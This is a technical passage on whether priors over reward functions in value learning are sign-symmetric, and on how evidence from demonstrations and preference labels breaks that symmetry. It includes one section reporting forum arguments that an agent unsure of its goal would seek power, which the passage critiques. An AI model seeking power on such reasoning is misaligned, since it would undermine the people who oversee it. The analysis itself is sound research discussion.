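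For a computable utility function, de Blanc's agent has well-defined expected utilities if and only if the function is bounded. The result covers utilities that depend only on what the agent observes, so it doesn't automatically extend to an agent whose utility depends on things it never observes.

Bounding utility has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas (2020) illustrate in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks favourable, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything. An agent that maximises expected value and puts no upper bound on the value of extra years will accept some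 series of swaps like this. If value is bounded, the agent eventually refuses, but it will also pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas call the unbounded agent reckless and the bounded one timid, and they find both unattractive. The only alternative they leave is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

### How much a small imbalance matters

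A prior over bounded reward functions avoids the undefined sums, so the zero in the cancellation theorem is well defined. If every policy's total reward lies between −1 and 1, a hypothesis with probability 10⁻²⁰ can't contribute more than 10⁻²⁰ to the average.

The probabilities of R and −R can also match exactly, because the designer chooses them. A designer who generates reward functions and flips a fair coin to decide the sign of each one makes R and −R equally likely, though there may not be a good reason to use the coin. In contrast, someone who uses an opposite hypothesis against the mugger has to claim that two probabilities about the world happen to agree to an enormous number of decimal places.

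Now suppose the coin is slightly unfair. Pressing the button is worth +S with probability 0.501 and −S with probability 0.499, so its expected value is 0.002 × S. Suppose pressing also has a known penalty of 1.

| Stake S | Expected value before the cost | Press? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | Yes |

In general, pressing is worthwhile when (2p − 1)S is greater than c, where p is the probability of the positive sign, S is the stake, and c is the reward given up by pressing. If S is 1,000,000 and c is 1, p only has to exceed 0.5000005. A bound on rewards therefore makes the imbalance harmless only if the bound is small compared with whatever else the agent cares about.

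When nothing else is at stake, even 0.002 decides the choice. This is the usual situation under a fully sign-symmetric prior, because effort and damage have no known downside. For every candidate reward function that penalizes them, an equally probable one rewards them. Pascal's gambler, by contrast, knows that he would prefer not to give up his time for religious observance.

When the stakes are small, misjudging the imbalance does little damage. If the agent believes p is 0.501 when the evidence supports 0.499, it presses a free button it should have left alone and loses 0.002 × S on average. The loss is 0.002 when S is 1 and 2,000 when S is 1,000,000. In the mugging, the same kind of mistake loses an astronomical number of lives in expectation.

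### Does ignorance justify assuming a balance?

The principle of indifference says that you should give possibilities the same probability if you have no reason to think one more likely than another. It would supply a reason for a symmetric prior, but its results can depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If the possibilities are that pressing the button helps or that it harms, the principle gives helping a probability of 1/2. Dividing harm into "harms a little" and "harms a lot" lowers that probability to 1/3.

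Philosophers have debated applying the principle of indifference to the distant effects of ordinary actions. James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, imagines a bandit in ancient Germany sparing a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Almost any action may have huge effects like this that no one can foresee. Lenman doubts that indifference can justify assuming that these effects cancel in expectation, which would let us decide on the basis of the foreseeable ones. He also argues that even if they did cancel, the foreseeable effects would give us only a very weak reason to act, like the reason to reject a plan for the D-Day landings because it would break a dog's leg.

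Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, defends the cancellation in what she calls simple cases. If you help someone across the road, you may change the timing of a hurricane or the identity of future children. But for every story in which the hurricane happens only if you help, there is another in which it happens only if you don't, and you have no more reason to believe one than the other. Greaves thinks a restricted principle of indifference is reasonable here, because reversing the roles determines which possibilities to compare. In complex cases, there are real reasons to expect each option to have better long-term effects than the other, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a donation that saves children's lives will also affect the size of the population, and there are arguments that this is good and arguments that it is bad. Being unable to weigh these arguments is not evidence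 that they are equally strong.

The forum essay *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* discusses a case of this second kind. If people could one day create vast numbers of new universes in a laboratory, the happiness or suffering inside them might outweigh everything else. The essay gives two reasons to doubt that the possible good and harm cancel perfectly. Physics limits which universes could arise, so there probably isn't an equal and opposite universe for every possible one. Our own universe is also some evidence about whether a typical one contains more happiness or suffering.

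By this standard, a value learner with no information about its reward is in a simple case, because swapping the labels turns any argument for R into an argument for −R. A designer who knows anything about people is not in that position, because people mostly avoid injury and seek out food, and a prior that makes love of injury as likely as fear of it ignores that knowledge. So indifference may justify a symmetric prior for an agent that knows nothing, but it doesn't follow that anyone should build such an agent.

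The agent could instead represent its ignorance with a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6 for θ = +1. Pressing the button is then worth between −0.2 and 0.2, while leaving it alone is worth 0. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, discusses a rule of Hájek's on which one action is definitely better than another only if its whole range of expected values lies above the other's. Under this rule, it is indeterminate whether the agent should press.

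This differs from a tie, which a small bonus would break. If the probability is exactly 0.5, adding a bonus of 0.01 for pressing makes pressing the better choice. With the range, the same bonus only moves the value of pressing to between −0.19 and 0.21, so the choice is still indeterminate. An agent with imprecise probabilities therefore doesn't act on every small imbalance, but it also gets less guidance.

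Duncan thinks the rule is too cautious. Suppose lottery A's expected payout is between $0 and $2,000 and lottery B's is between $1,999 and $5,997. B is surely the better choice, but the rule doesn't favour it because the ranges overlap by a dollar. He suggests applying the standard rules for choosing without probabilities to the expected values themselves. If the agent picks the option with the best minimum, it leaves the button alone, since 0 is better than −0.2. If it instead minimises its largest possible regret, the two options tie at 0.2.

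He also warns that some ranges make learning impossible. If you say the probability of God's existence could be as low as 0, no experience can raise that lower limit, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0. The same is true of a value learner that expresses complete ignorance as a range from 0 to 1. Its range stays 0 to 1 even after the lamp above the button glows green. An agent that starts with 0.4 to 0.6 moves to roughly 0.73 to 0.86 after seeing the same light, and can press the button with confidence.

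### Must an agent that doesn't know its goal prepare for any goal?

Some forum posts use Pascal's reasoning to predict what an agent with an unknown goal would do. One of them, *orthogonality thesis is wrong*, disputes the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It argues that an agent that knows its goal should pursue it, and an agent that knows it has no goal can do anything. An agent that doesn't know its goal should prepare for any goal, which in practice means seeking power. *Alignment is not intelligent* makes the same argument about an agent that has no preferences now but might have some later.

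*AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* adds an infinite stake by arguing that an infinitely valuable outcome must have a probability above 0, because nobody can prove it impossible. The post concludes that any action that might lead to such an outcome outweighs everything else, so the agent will pursue it whatever goal its designers intended.

Commenters challenged several steps in the argument. One pointed out that the existence of unknowable truths doesn't show that any particular statement might be true, and another that "an outcome with infinite utility" may not be defined well enough to have a probability. Someone else asked why the agent should care about fulfilling its hypothetical goals instead of thwarting or ignoring them. The argument also assumes that the agent maximises expected value, and a commenter noted that an agent could consistently maximise something else, such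 as its median reward.

The infinite version fails even if you grant those steps. If the agent knows nothing about its goal, an outcome that is infinitely good under one candidate is infinitely bad under the opposite candidate, and the agent has no reason to think either candidate more likely. The expected value of pursuing the outcome is then ∞ − ∞, which is undefined and gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid power. A commenter made the related point that opposed infinite possibilities do "not quite" cancel but do make the usual calculations break down. If you exclude infinitely bad outcomes to rescue the argument, you have assumed something about the goal, and you still face Hájek's objection, because every action has some chance of leading to the infinitely good outcome.

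The finite version is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent can gather resources now and will find out later whether its goal is R or −R. The resources will help in either case, so gathering them has positive expected value even though the prior is symmetric. But if the agent uses the resources without first learning its goal, whatever it does with them is as likely to be harmful as helpful, so they are worth nothing in expectation.

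## Are the priors used in practice symmetric?

Many standard priors make R and −R equally likely, often as a side effect of a convenient formula, though designers don't have to use a symmetric prior. Researchers mostly use these priors for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

### One distribution for every state

Ramachandran and Amir proposed four priors in their 2007 paper. Each draws every state's reward r independently from a single distribution, whose shape depends on the kind of problem:

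- **Uniform:** every r between −M and M is equally likely, where M is the largest possible reward. This is for a designer with no particular expectations.
- **Gaussian:** the density is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), so most rewards are fairly close to 0.
- **Laplace:** the density is proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), which has a sharper peak at 0 and allows more extreme rewards.
- **Beta:** rewards lie between 0 and M, and the density is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/M. It peaks at both ends. This is for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones.

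The uniform, Gaussian and Laplace densities depend only on the size of r, so those priors are sign-symmetric. The Beta prior rules out negative rewards, so it isn't sign-symmetric, but it becomes so if you subtract M/2 from every reward. The agent is still indifferent under the Beta prior because every state has the same mean reward, M/2.

The Beta prior's symmetry also fits its purpose badly. A state has about a 20% chance of a reward in the top tenth of the range and the same chance of one in the bottom tenth, so goals are as common as worthless states. A skewed Beta distribution would make goals rarer, but the agent would still be indifferent, because every state would have the same mean reward. To remove this indifference, the prior has to differ between states, for instance by making the exit of a maze more likely to be a goal than the corridors.

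### Priors over feature weights

Large problems have too many states to give each one its own reward. Designers instead describe a state by a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and make the reward a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_d φ_d(s),

where φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s and w₁ is its weight. Reversing the sign of every weight turns R into −R, so the prior over reward functions is sign-symmetric if the prior over weights is.

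*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) learns the weights by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. Its prior is uniform over the unit ball, the set of weight vectors with length at most 1. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) restricts the weights to the surface of the ball, which fixes the scale of the rewards. Both the ball and its surface contain −w whenever they contain w, so these priors are sign-symmetric. In a driving task, for example, they make a reward for collisions as probable as a penalty for them.

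A designer who knows the sign of even one weight can make the prior asymmetric. With two features, a uniform prior over the unit disc gives each weight a mean of 0. If the designer keeps only the half where w₁ is positive, the mean of w₁ rises to 4/(3π), or about 0.42, so the agent has a reason to act before it asks any questions.

Other methods use a Gaussian process, which assigns the rewards of any set of states a joint Gaussian distribution and usually gives similar states similar rewards. If its mean is zero everywhere, the prior is sign-symmetric whatever the correlations are, because changing the sign of every reward leaves the correlations between them unchanged.

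Zero-mean Gaussian priors are still used. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) infer the rewards of several experts without knowing how many different reward functions they have. The prior is a Dirichlet process, in which each new expert either shares an earlier expert's reward weights or gets new ones from the base distribution N(0, I). Each new weight is therefore drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

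This prior stays the same if all the experts' weights change sign together, but not if only one expert's do. The second expert shares the first one's weights with probability 1/(1 + α), where α controls how often experts get new weights. The main experiments use α = 5, which makes this probability 1/6. If you knew that the first expert's weights were w, the mean for the second would be w/6 instead of 0, so the second expert's expected values would no longer cancel.

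The paper's main test uses nearly opposite reward functions. Half of the 20 simulated trajectories came from experts who liked red objects and disliked blue ones, and half from experts with the reverse preferences. Katupilla and Lakshminath's method separated the two groups perfectly, whereas a baseline that fits one reward function to everybody could not separate them at all. The recovered weights were much less accurate. After rescaling to length 1, they were on average 1.355 away from the true weights, almost as far as two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are from each other (1.414).

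### Centred on zero, but not neutral between policies

The uniform prior has a different kind of bias. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) demonstrate it in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* for rewards that depend on both the state and the action. They draw each reward uniformly from −1 to 1 and ask how likely each policy is to be optimal. They argue that a truly uninformative prior would make all deterministic policies equally likely to be optimal, which the uniform prior does not do.

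Their counterexample has two states, which we can think of as rooms. In room 1, the agent can stay or move to room 2. In room 2, it can do X or Y, and it remains there either way. Consider the policy "stay in room 1, and do X in room 2". It is optimal if

r(stay) ≥ (1 − γ) r(move) + γ r(X) and r(X) ≥ r(Y).

As γ approaches 1, the reward for the single move stops mattering, and the conditions become r(stay) ≥ r(X) ≥ r(Y). The four rewards fill a cube in four dimensions with volume 2⁴ = 16. The part of it that meets the conditions has volume 8/3, so the policy is optimal with probability 1/6 rather than 1/4. The same reasoning covers the other three policies:

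| In room 1 | In room 2 | Chance of being best | Chance of being worst | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | X | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Stay | Y | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Move | X | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Move | Y | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Reversing the rewards turns the best policy into the worst. Moving is therefore part of the worst policy as often as it is part of the best, and the expected values still cancel. So the bias that Lazzati and Metelli found gives an agent that maximises expected value no reason to move.

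Whether this example shows a bias depends on what you count, which is the same difficulty we saw with the principle of indifference. An agent that starts in room 1 and stays there never has to choose between X and Y, so the first two rows describe the same behaviour. If you count each behaviour once, the probability is 1/3 for staying, 1/3 for moving and doing X, and 1/3 for moving and doing Y.

Lazzati and Metelli's example with rewards that depend only on the state is harder to explain away. At every step, the agent can stay in its current room or switch to the other one. Starting from room 1, staying forever is optimal with probability 1/2, and so is moving once and then staying. Switching forever is optimal with probability 0, because it requires the two rooms to have exactly the same reward. These three behaviours are distinct, but their probabilities are unequal. However, the bias comes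 from the environment as much as from the prior. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that when rewards depend on state and action, the uniform prior has no bias towards any deterministic policy when averaged over uniformly random transition probabilities.

With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the uniform prior favours people who care little about the choice. For one state, two actions and β = 1, the difference between the rewards must equal the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first action. The rewards consistent with an even choice form a line of length 2, measured along one reward. For someone who chooses the first action a third of the time, the length is 2 − ln 2, about 1.31. Sign symmetry requires the same length for someone who chooses it two-thirds of the time.

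### Are the replacement priors symmetric?

Lazzati and Metelli propose replacement priors that limit the values of policies instead of the rewards themselves. If the demonstrator acts optimally, any reward function can be written as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − L(s, a),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. V(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s. L(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterward, so it is 0 for the best action and positive for worse ones.

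Their prior is uniform over the reward functions for which V(s) lies between −C₁k and C₁k in every state and no loss exceeds C₂. C₁ and C₂ are constants that the designer chooses, and k depends on the optimal policy:

k = |det(I − γP)|^(−1/n),

where n is the number of states and P is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy. With m actions in each state, the set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal has volume

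|det(I − γP)| × (2C₁k)ⁿ × C₂^(n(m − 1)) = (2C₁)ⁿ C₂^(n(m − 1)).

The determinant converts a volume of values and losses into a volume of rewards, and k cancels the determinant. The result is the same for every policy, so each deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal.

This prior is not sign-symmetric. With one state and two actions, the better action's reward must lie between −C₁ and C₁, and the other action's reward can be up to C₂ lower. If C₁ = C₂ = 1, the prior allows the rewards (−1, −2) but excludes their negation, (1, 2), because the better action's reward would be 2, which is above the limit of 1.

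The agent is still indifferent. An action has an average reward of 0 when it is the best and −C₂/2 when it isn't. Each action is best with probability 1/m, so every action in every state has a mean reward of −(C₂/2)(1 − 1/m). In the example with two actions, the mean is −1/4. Because this constant is negative, an agent that could end the process would do so immediately.

The replacement prior for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator isn't sign-symmetric either, and it can break the tie. It omits k, so optimal policies are no longer equally probable, although it treats different random policies evenly. In the two-room example with γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.1² = 0.01 for policies that stay in room 1 and 0.1 for policies that leave it, so moving is optimal with probability 10/11. With C₂ = 1, the mean rewards are about −0.45 for staying, −0.05 for moving, and −0.25 for both X and Y. Over an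 unlimited future, staying is worth about −4.5 and moving about −2.3, so an agent with this prior would move before seeing any behaviour.

That preference comes from how the rooms connect, not from what people want. Lazzati and Metelli use the priors as a mathematical tool for choosing among the reward functions that fit a demonstration, and don't claim that real reward functions follow these distributions. The priors also depend on the environment in which the demonstration took place. They show that a prior that is unbiased in one environment can be biased in another with the same states and actions but different transitions. In their example, with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, one policy is optimal in the new environment with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3.

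The advantage of these priors is that the mean reward after a demonstration has a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator, after shifting and rescaling, it is

- 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the demonstrator visits;
- 0 for every other action in those states;
- 1/m for every action in the states the demonstrator never visits.

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who visits every state, the mean reward of an action is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the most common action in that state. If someone presses the button 73% of the time, pressing has a mean reward of 0 and leaving it alone has a mean reward of ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1. This recovers the reward difference of 1 that produced the behaviour at β = 1. In the formula for an optimal demonstrator, the actions in an unvisited state still have equal rewards, because the demonstration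 contains no evidence about them.

### Priors that favour one direction

Designers can also break the tie deliberately by giving the prior a mean that varies between states. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, inferred the rewards of two players in a simplified soccer game from their complete policies. Their weakest prior for player A was a Gaussian with a mean of 0.8 when A had the ball and −0.8 when the opponent had it. More informative priors put the positive rewards near the goal A was attacking.

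They also varied the correlations. One set of priors treated all rewards as independent, while another encoded facts about them, for example that a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position. Adding these correlations to the weakest mean cut the average error in the inferred chances of scoring from 0.45 to 0.07. Switching to the best-informed mean without adding the correlations cut it only to 0.21.

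Correlations between rewards stay the same when the reward function's sign is flipped, so a designer can put much of what they know into a sign-symmetric prior, where it can become useful once evidence arrives. But correlations alone don't determine which way the agent should act. Every prior in the soccer experiment had a non-zero mean, so the results don't show how well correlations would work with a mean of zero.

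*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a complete reward function, r⁰, and learns a correction, r′, from preferences between short clips of a robot's behaviour. The reward is then r = r⁰ + r′. In theory, r has a Gaussian prior centred on r⁰, which leads to a penalty of ‖r′‖² on large corrections. This prior is symmetric around r⁰ instead of around 0. If the button's value θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then pressing it has an expected value of 0.5 before any evidence, and θ = +1 is e, or about 2.7, times as probable as θ = −1.

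The starting reward can come from several sources. For robot arms, Cao and colleagues wrote one by hand that penalises the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its target. They also had a language model write reward functions, and learned others from demonstrations. In simulation, all three types outperformed a standard method that learns from preferences without a starting reward. (A designer could instead treat a written reward as evidence about the true one, which is the idea behind inverse reward design.)

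Cao and colleagues report that their method is robust even to starting rewards with reversed meanings, but their implementation limits how much it can correct. They rescale r⁰ to have a standard deviation of about 1, then replace the Gaussian penalty with a bound that keeps the correction r′ between −1 and 1. The correction can therefore reverse the order of two outcomes only if their starting rewards differ by less than 2. A true Gaussian prior has no such limit, so enough evidence could overturn any starting preference.

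Another approach takes the candidate goals from things people have made. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues train an assistant that helps a person build a house in the game Minecraft without knowing which house the person has in mind. The candidates are houses that people built. Suppose 60% of them have a block in a certain position, and a correct block is worth 1 while a wrong one is worth −1. Placing a block there then has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 before the person has done anything.

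The collection contains no goal of making a particular house as wrong as possible, so for each R that it includes, −R has probability 0. This makes the prior more asymmetric than a Gaussian centred on r⁰, which gives every reward function some probability density. It is also harder to correct, because if a person wants something unlike any house in the collection, the assistant can't infer that exact goal, however long it watches.

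The table lists what breaks the tie under each prior. When evidence breaks the tie, the agent also needs a likelihood that differs between R and −R.

| Method | Prior | Sign-symmetric? | What breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Amir | Uniform, Gaussian or Laplace, the same for every state | Yes | Demonstrations |
| Ramachandran and Amir | Beta between 0 and M, the same for every state | Only after subtracting M/2 | Demonstrations |
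| Sadigh and colleagues; Brown and colleagues | Uniform over the unit ball of weights or its surface | Yes | Preferences between trajectories |
| Gaussian-process methods | Gaussian process with zero mean | Yes | Demonstrations or preferences |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath | Dirichlet process with base N(0, I) | Yes, if all experts' weights change sign together | Demonstrations, including other experts' |
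| Lazzati and Metelli, optimal demonstrator | Uniform over reward functions with limited values and losses, adjusted by k | No | Demonstrations, because the mean reward is constant |
| Lazzati and Metelli, Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | The same kind of limits without k | No | In some environments, the prior itself; otherwise demonstrations |
| Lin and colleagues | Gaussian with a mean set by hand | No | The designer's knowledge of the game |
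| Cao and colleagues | Gaussian centred on a given reward function | No | The given reward function |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Houses that people built | No | The choice of houses |

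## How does evidence about what people want break the symmetry?

With most priors that researchers use, an agent without evidence has no reason to prefer one action to another. Evidence can change this only if it is more probable under some reward function than under that function's negative.

### The rule for likelihoods

Write L(D | R) for the probability of evidence D if R is the true reward function. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probabilities of R and its negative are

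P(R | D) = P(R) L(D | R) / P(D)

P(−R | D) = P(−R) L(D | −R) / P(D).

A sign-symmetric prior has P(R) = P(−R), so dividing the first line by the second leaves

P(R | D) / P(−R | D) = L(D | R) / L(D | −R).

If the evidence is equally probable under R and −R for every R, a sign-symmetric prior gives a sign-symmetric posterior. The cancellation theorem then applies to the posterior, so every policy that ignores further evidence still has an expected value of 0, however much evidence the agent has already collected.

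The same pairing shows how far the evidence moves the mean reward function. Adding up the contributions of R and −R gives

R̄ = Σ P(R) [L(D | R) − L(D | −R)] R / P(D),

where the sum counts each pair of opposites once. Each pair pulls the mean towards whichever member makes the evidence more probable. (The agent can still be indifferent after an asymmetric update if the pulls from different pairs offset each other, or if they raise every action's mean by the same amount.)

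Evidence can therefore be informative without helping the agent choose. Suppose an engineer tells the agent that the button is worth either +5 or −5, rather than ±1, as it had assumed. The stakes are higher, but pressing still has an expected value of 0. Similarly, if a person hesitates for a long time before choosing between two options, the options are probably close in value, but the hesitation would be just as likely if their values were swapped.

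### What one press is worth

Suppose the agent watches a person who knows θ. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person presses the button with probability 0.73 if θ = +1 and 0.27 if θ = −1. If the agent starts with an even prior and sees one press, its posterior probability that θ = +1 is 0.73, so the expected value of pressing rises from 0 to 0.46.

Each further press multiplies the odds in favour of θ = +1 by the same factor:

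P(press | +1) / P(press | −1) = (1 + exp(β)) / (1 + exp(−β)) = exp(β).

After n presses the odds are exp(nβ) to 1. Converting them to a probability p gives an expected value of

2p − 1 = (exp(nβ) − 1) / (exp(nβ) + 1) = tanh(nβ/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 as its argument grows.

| Presses observed | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
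| 2 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.9998 |

One press from a person with β = 3 gives the same evidence as three presses from a person with β = 1. A person with β = 0 presses half the time whatever θ is, so the two likelihoods are equal and the agent learns nothing, even from a thousand presses. For any positive β, the formula assumes that people choose the option with the higher reward more often than the one with the lower reward.

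When the person declines to press, the odds shrink by the same factor, so n is the number of presses minus the number of refusals. Seven presses and four refusals give the agent the same odds as three presses. The formula also treats each press as separate evidence, but if the person presses a second time only out of habit, the second press adds no evidence.

With β = 1 and a known penalty of 0.8 for pressing, the agent presses only after seeing three presses, because two raise the expected value to just 0.76.

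The rule works the same way when the prior allows a continuous range of values. If θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, one press at β = 1 moves the expected value from 0 to 0.41.

With more than two options, the agent may prefer an action that it has never seen anyone take. In the earlier example with three actions, the rewards of A, B and C are equally likely to be (3, −1, 0) or (−3, 1, 0). If a person has β = 1, they choose C with probability 0.05 under the first reward function and 0.27 under the second, because choosing C means giving up 3 in the first case and only 1 in the second. After the agent sees the person choose C, the posterior probability of the first reward function is therefore 0.15. The mean rewards are then −2.1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C, so the agent picks B.

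The noise in these choices could come from reasons hidden from the observer rather than from mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys a tradition in economics that reaches the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but that the observer can't see all their reasons. If the hidden reasons follow the bell-shaped extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form. An agent would update in the same way under either interpretation. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

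### Comparisons and reversed labels

From people's choices between pairs of answers, developers of language models train a reward model that gives each answer a score r. The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B | r) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. It depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probabilities.

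Changing the sign of every score does matter. It swaps the probabilities of the two possible labels:

P(A preferred to B | −r) = P(B preferred to A | r).

A label in favour of A is therefore evidence for whichever of r and −r gives A the higher score, and a label in favour of B is evidence for the other. (If r gives both answers the same score, neither label favours either sign.) The equation also means that if every label in a dataset is reversed, the new labels are exactly as likely under −r as the originals were under r. With a sign-symmetric prior, reversing the labels therefore swaps the posterior probabilities of r and −r. The mean reward function changes sign, and an agent that maximises it will seek out the answers people liked least.

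If the preference labels were reversed, the fitting procedure would not reveal the error. Training chooses r to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and −r fits the reversed labels equally well. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum in its last layer, so it can represent −r by changing the sign of those weights. Testing on new comparisons doesn't help if their labels are reversed too. Only information from another source, such as a prior that already favours one direction, could conflict with the labels.

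Suppose instead that each label is reversed with probability ε, and that the agent knows ε. If r(A) − r(B) is equally likely to be +1 or −1, one label favouring A moves the expected difference from 0 to (1 − 2ε) × 0.46.

| Chance that a label is reversed | Expected difference after one label for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.37 |

At ε = 0.5, the labels are right half the time. Every label is equally probable under r and −r, so the tie remains however many labels the agent collects. If the agent knows that labels are usually wrong, it can learn as much from them as from labels that are usually right.

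An agent that doesn't know the labels are random can do much worse than stay undecided. Suppose it sees 100 random labels for the same pair of answers and treats them as ordinary Bradley–Terry choices. The labels split exactly 50–50 only about 8% of the time. Otherwise one answer leads by at least two labels, which gives an expected difference of at least 0.76 in its favor. The agent is then confident in a direction determined only by chance. A prior that allows differences close to 0 reduces this problem, because a nearly even split then suggests that the two answers are about equally good.

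### Why the all-zero reward function doesn't win

Ng and Russell (2000) asked in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. The all-zero function is always one of them, because every policy is optimal when the reward is constant.

Finding a reward function that fits is therefore not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe Ng and Russell's remedy of choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) similarly proposes maximising the gap between the expert's expected reward and that of a policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. Both methods rule out the all-zero function because it leaves no gap. They also distinguish R from −R, since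 −R would make the expert's policy the worst one available.

A noisy-choice likelihood needs no extra rule of this kind, because it measures how probable the behaviour is under each reward function, whereas Ng and Russell's condition tests only whether the behaviour could be optimal. If θ = 0, a Boltzmann-rational person presses half the time, so ten presses in a row have probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If θ = +1 and β = 1, the probability is 0.73¹⁰, or about 0.044, which is 45 times higher. Seven presses out of ten are enough for θ = +1 to fit better than θ = 0. With five out of ten, θ = 0 fits about three times better than either +1 or −1, which is reasonable because the person seems indifferent.

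If the person presses every time, larger values of θ always fit better than smaller ones, so the prior has to limit the size of the reward.

The all-zero function also can't change the direction of a Bayesian agent's preference. It is its own negative, so it adds nothing to the mean reward, and giving it some probability only moves the mean closer to zero. If rewards of −1, 0 and +1 are equally likely at first, one press moves the expected value to 0.31, compared with 0.46 without the all-zero function. After ten presses, the expected value with all three rewards included is 0.98.

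In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) exclude constant reward functions in a related way. They assume that the expert gives up some reward to satisfy a regulariser, a term added to the objective that usually favours varied behaviour. The most common regulariser is entropy, which measures how random a policy is. With entropy as the regulariser, an expert whose rewards are all equal would choose uniformly at random, so a constant reward function explains only uniformly random behaviour.

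### What choices leave open

Even unlimited observations of a Boltzmann-rational person don't fully determine the reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two reward functions produce the same choices if and only if a combination of two kinds of change turns one into the other.

One kind is potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. For any function Φ of the state, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a person walks into a kitchen and can't leave, with γ = 0.9. One reward function gives 0.9 for entering and nothing afterwards. Another gives nothing for entering and 0.1 for each later step. The discounted rewards for those later steps add up to 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, so both reward functions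 lead to the same behaviour.

The other kind, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose pressing a button produces a red box or a blue box with equal probability. The boxes might be worth 1 each, or the red one might be worth 5 and the blue one −3. Pressing is worth 1 on average in both cases, so people's choices can't show which is true.

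Neither kind of change affects how the policies rank in the environment where the choices took place. Negation reverses the ranking, so R and −R can't produce the same choices unless R makes all policies equally good. Given enough choices, the agent therefore learns the sign along with the rest of the ranking. If the agent assumes the wrong positive β, it infers a reward function of the wrong scale, but Skalse and Abate show the ranking is still correct.

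This guarantee no longer holds if the agent uses the reward function in another environment. If the button now always produces the blue box, pressing is worth 1 under one of the two explanations and −3 under the other. Skalse and Abate prove this more generally, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when the functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when their rankings are exactly opposite. If any transition probability differs in the new environment, the reward functions that explain the person's behaviour equally well include pairs whose distance is 1 or as close to 1 as you like. The ambiguity between a reward function and its opposite can therefore return after the agent has resolved it.

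Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions make a difference. In the kitchen example with γ = 0.5, entering is worth 0.9 under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second, so an alternative worth 0.5 would be worse than entering under the first and better under the second. For the same reason, a learner that is slightly wrong about a person's discount factor or environment can make very large errors about the reward.

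A Bayesian agent can still act in the new environment by relying on its prior for what the evidence doesn't determine. If the prior treats red and blue alike, the posterior mean is 1 for each box, and the agent presses. But the equal split comes from the prior, since the evidence supports only the average of the two boxes.

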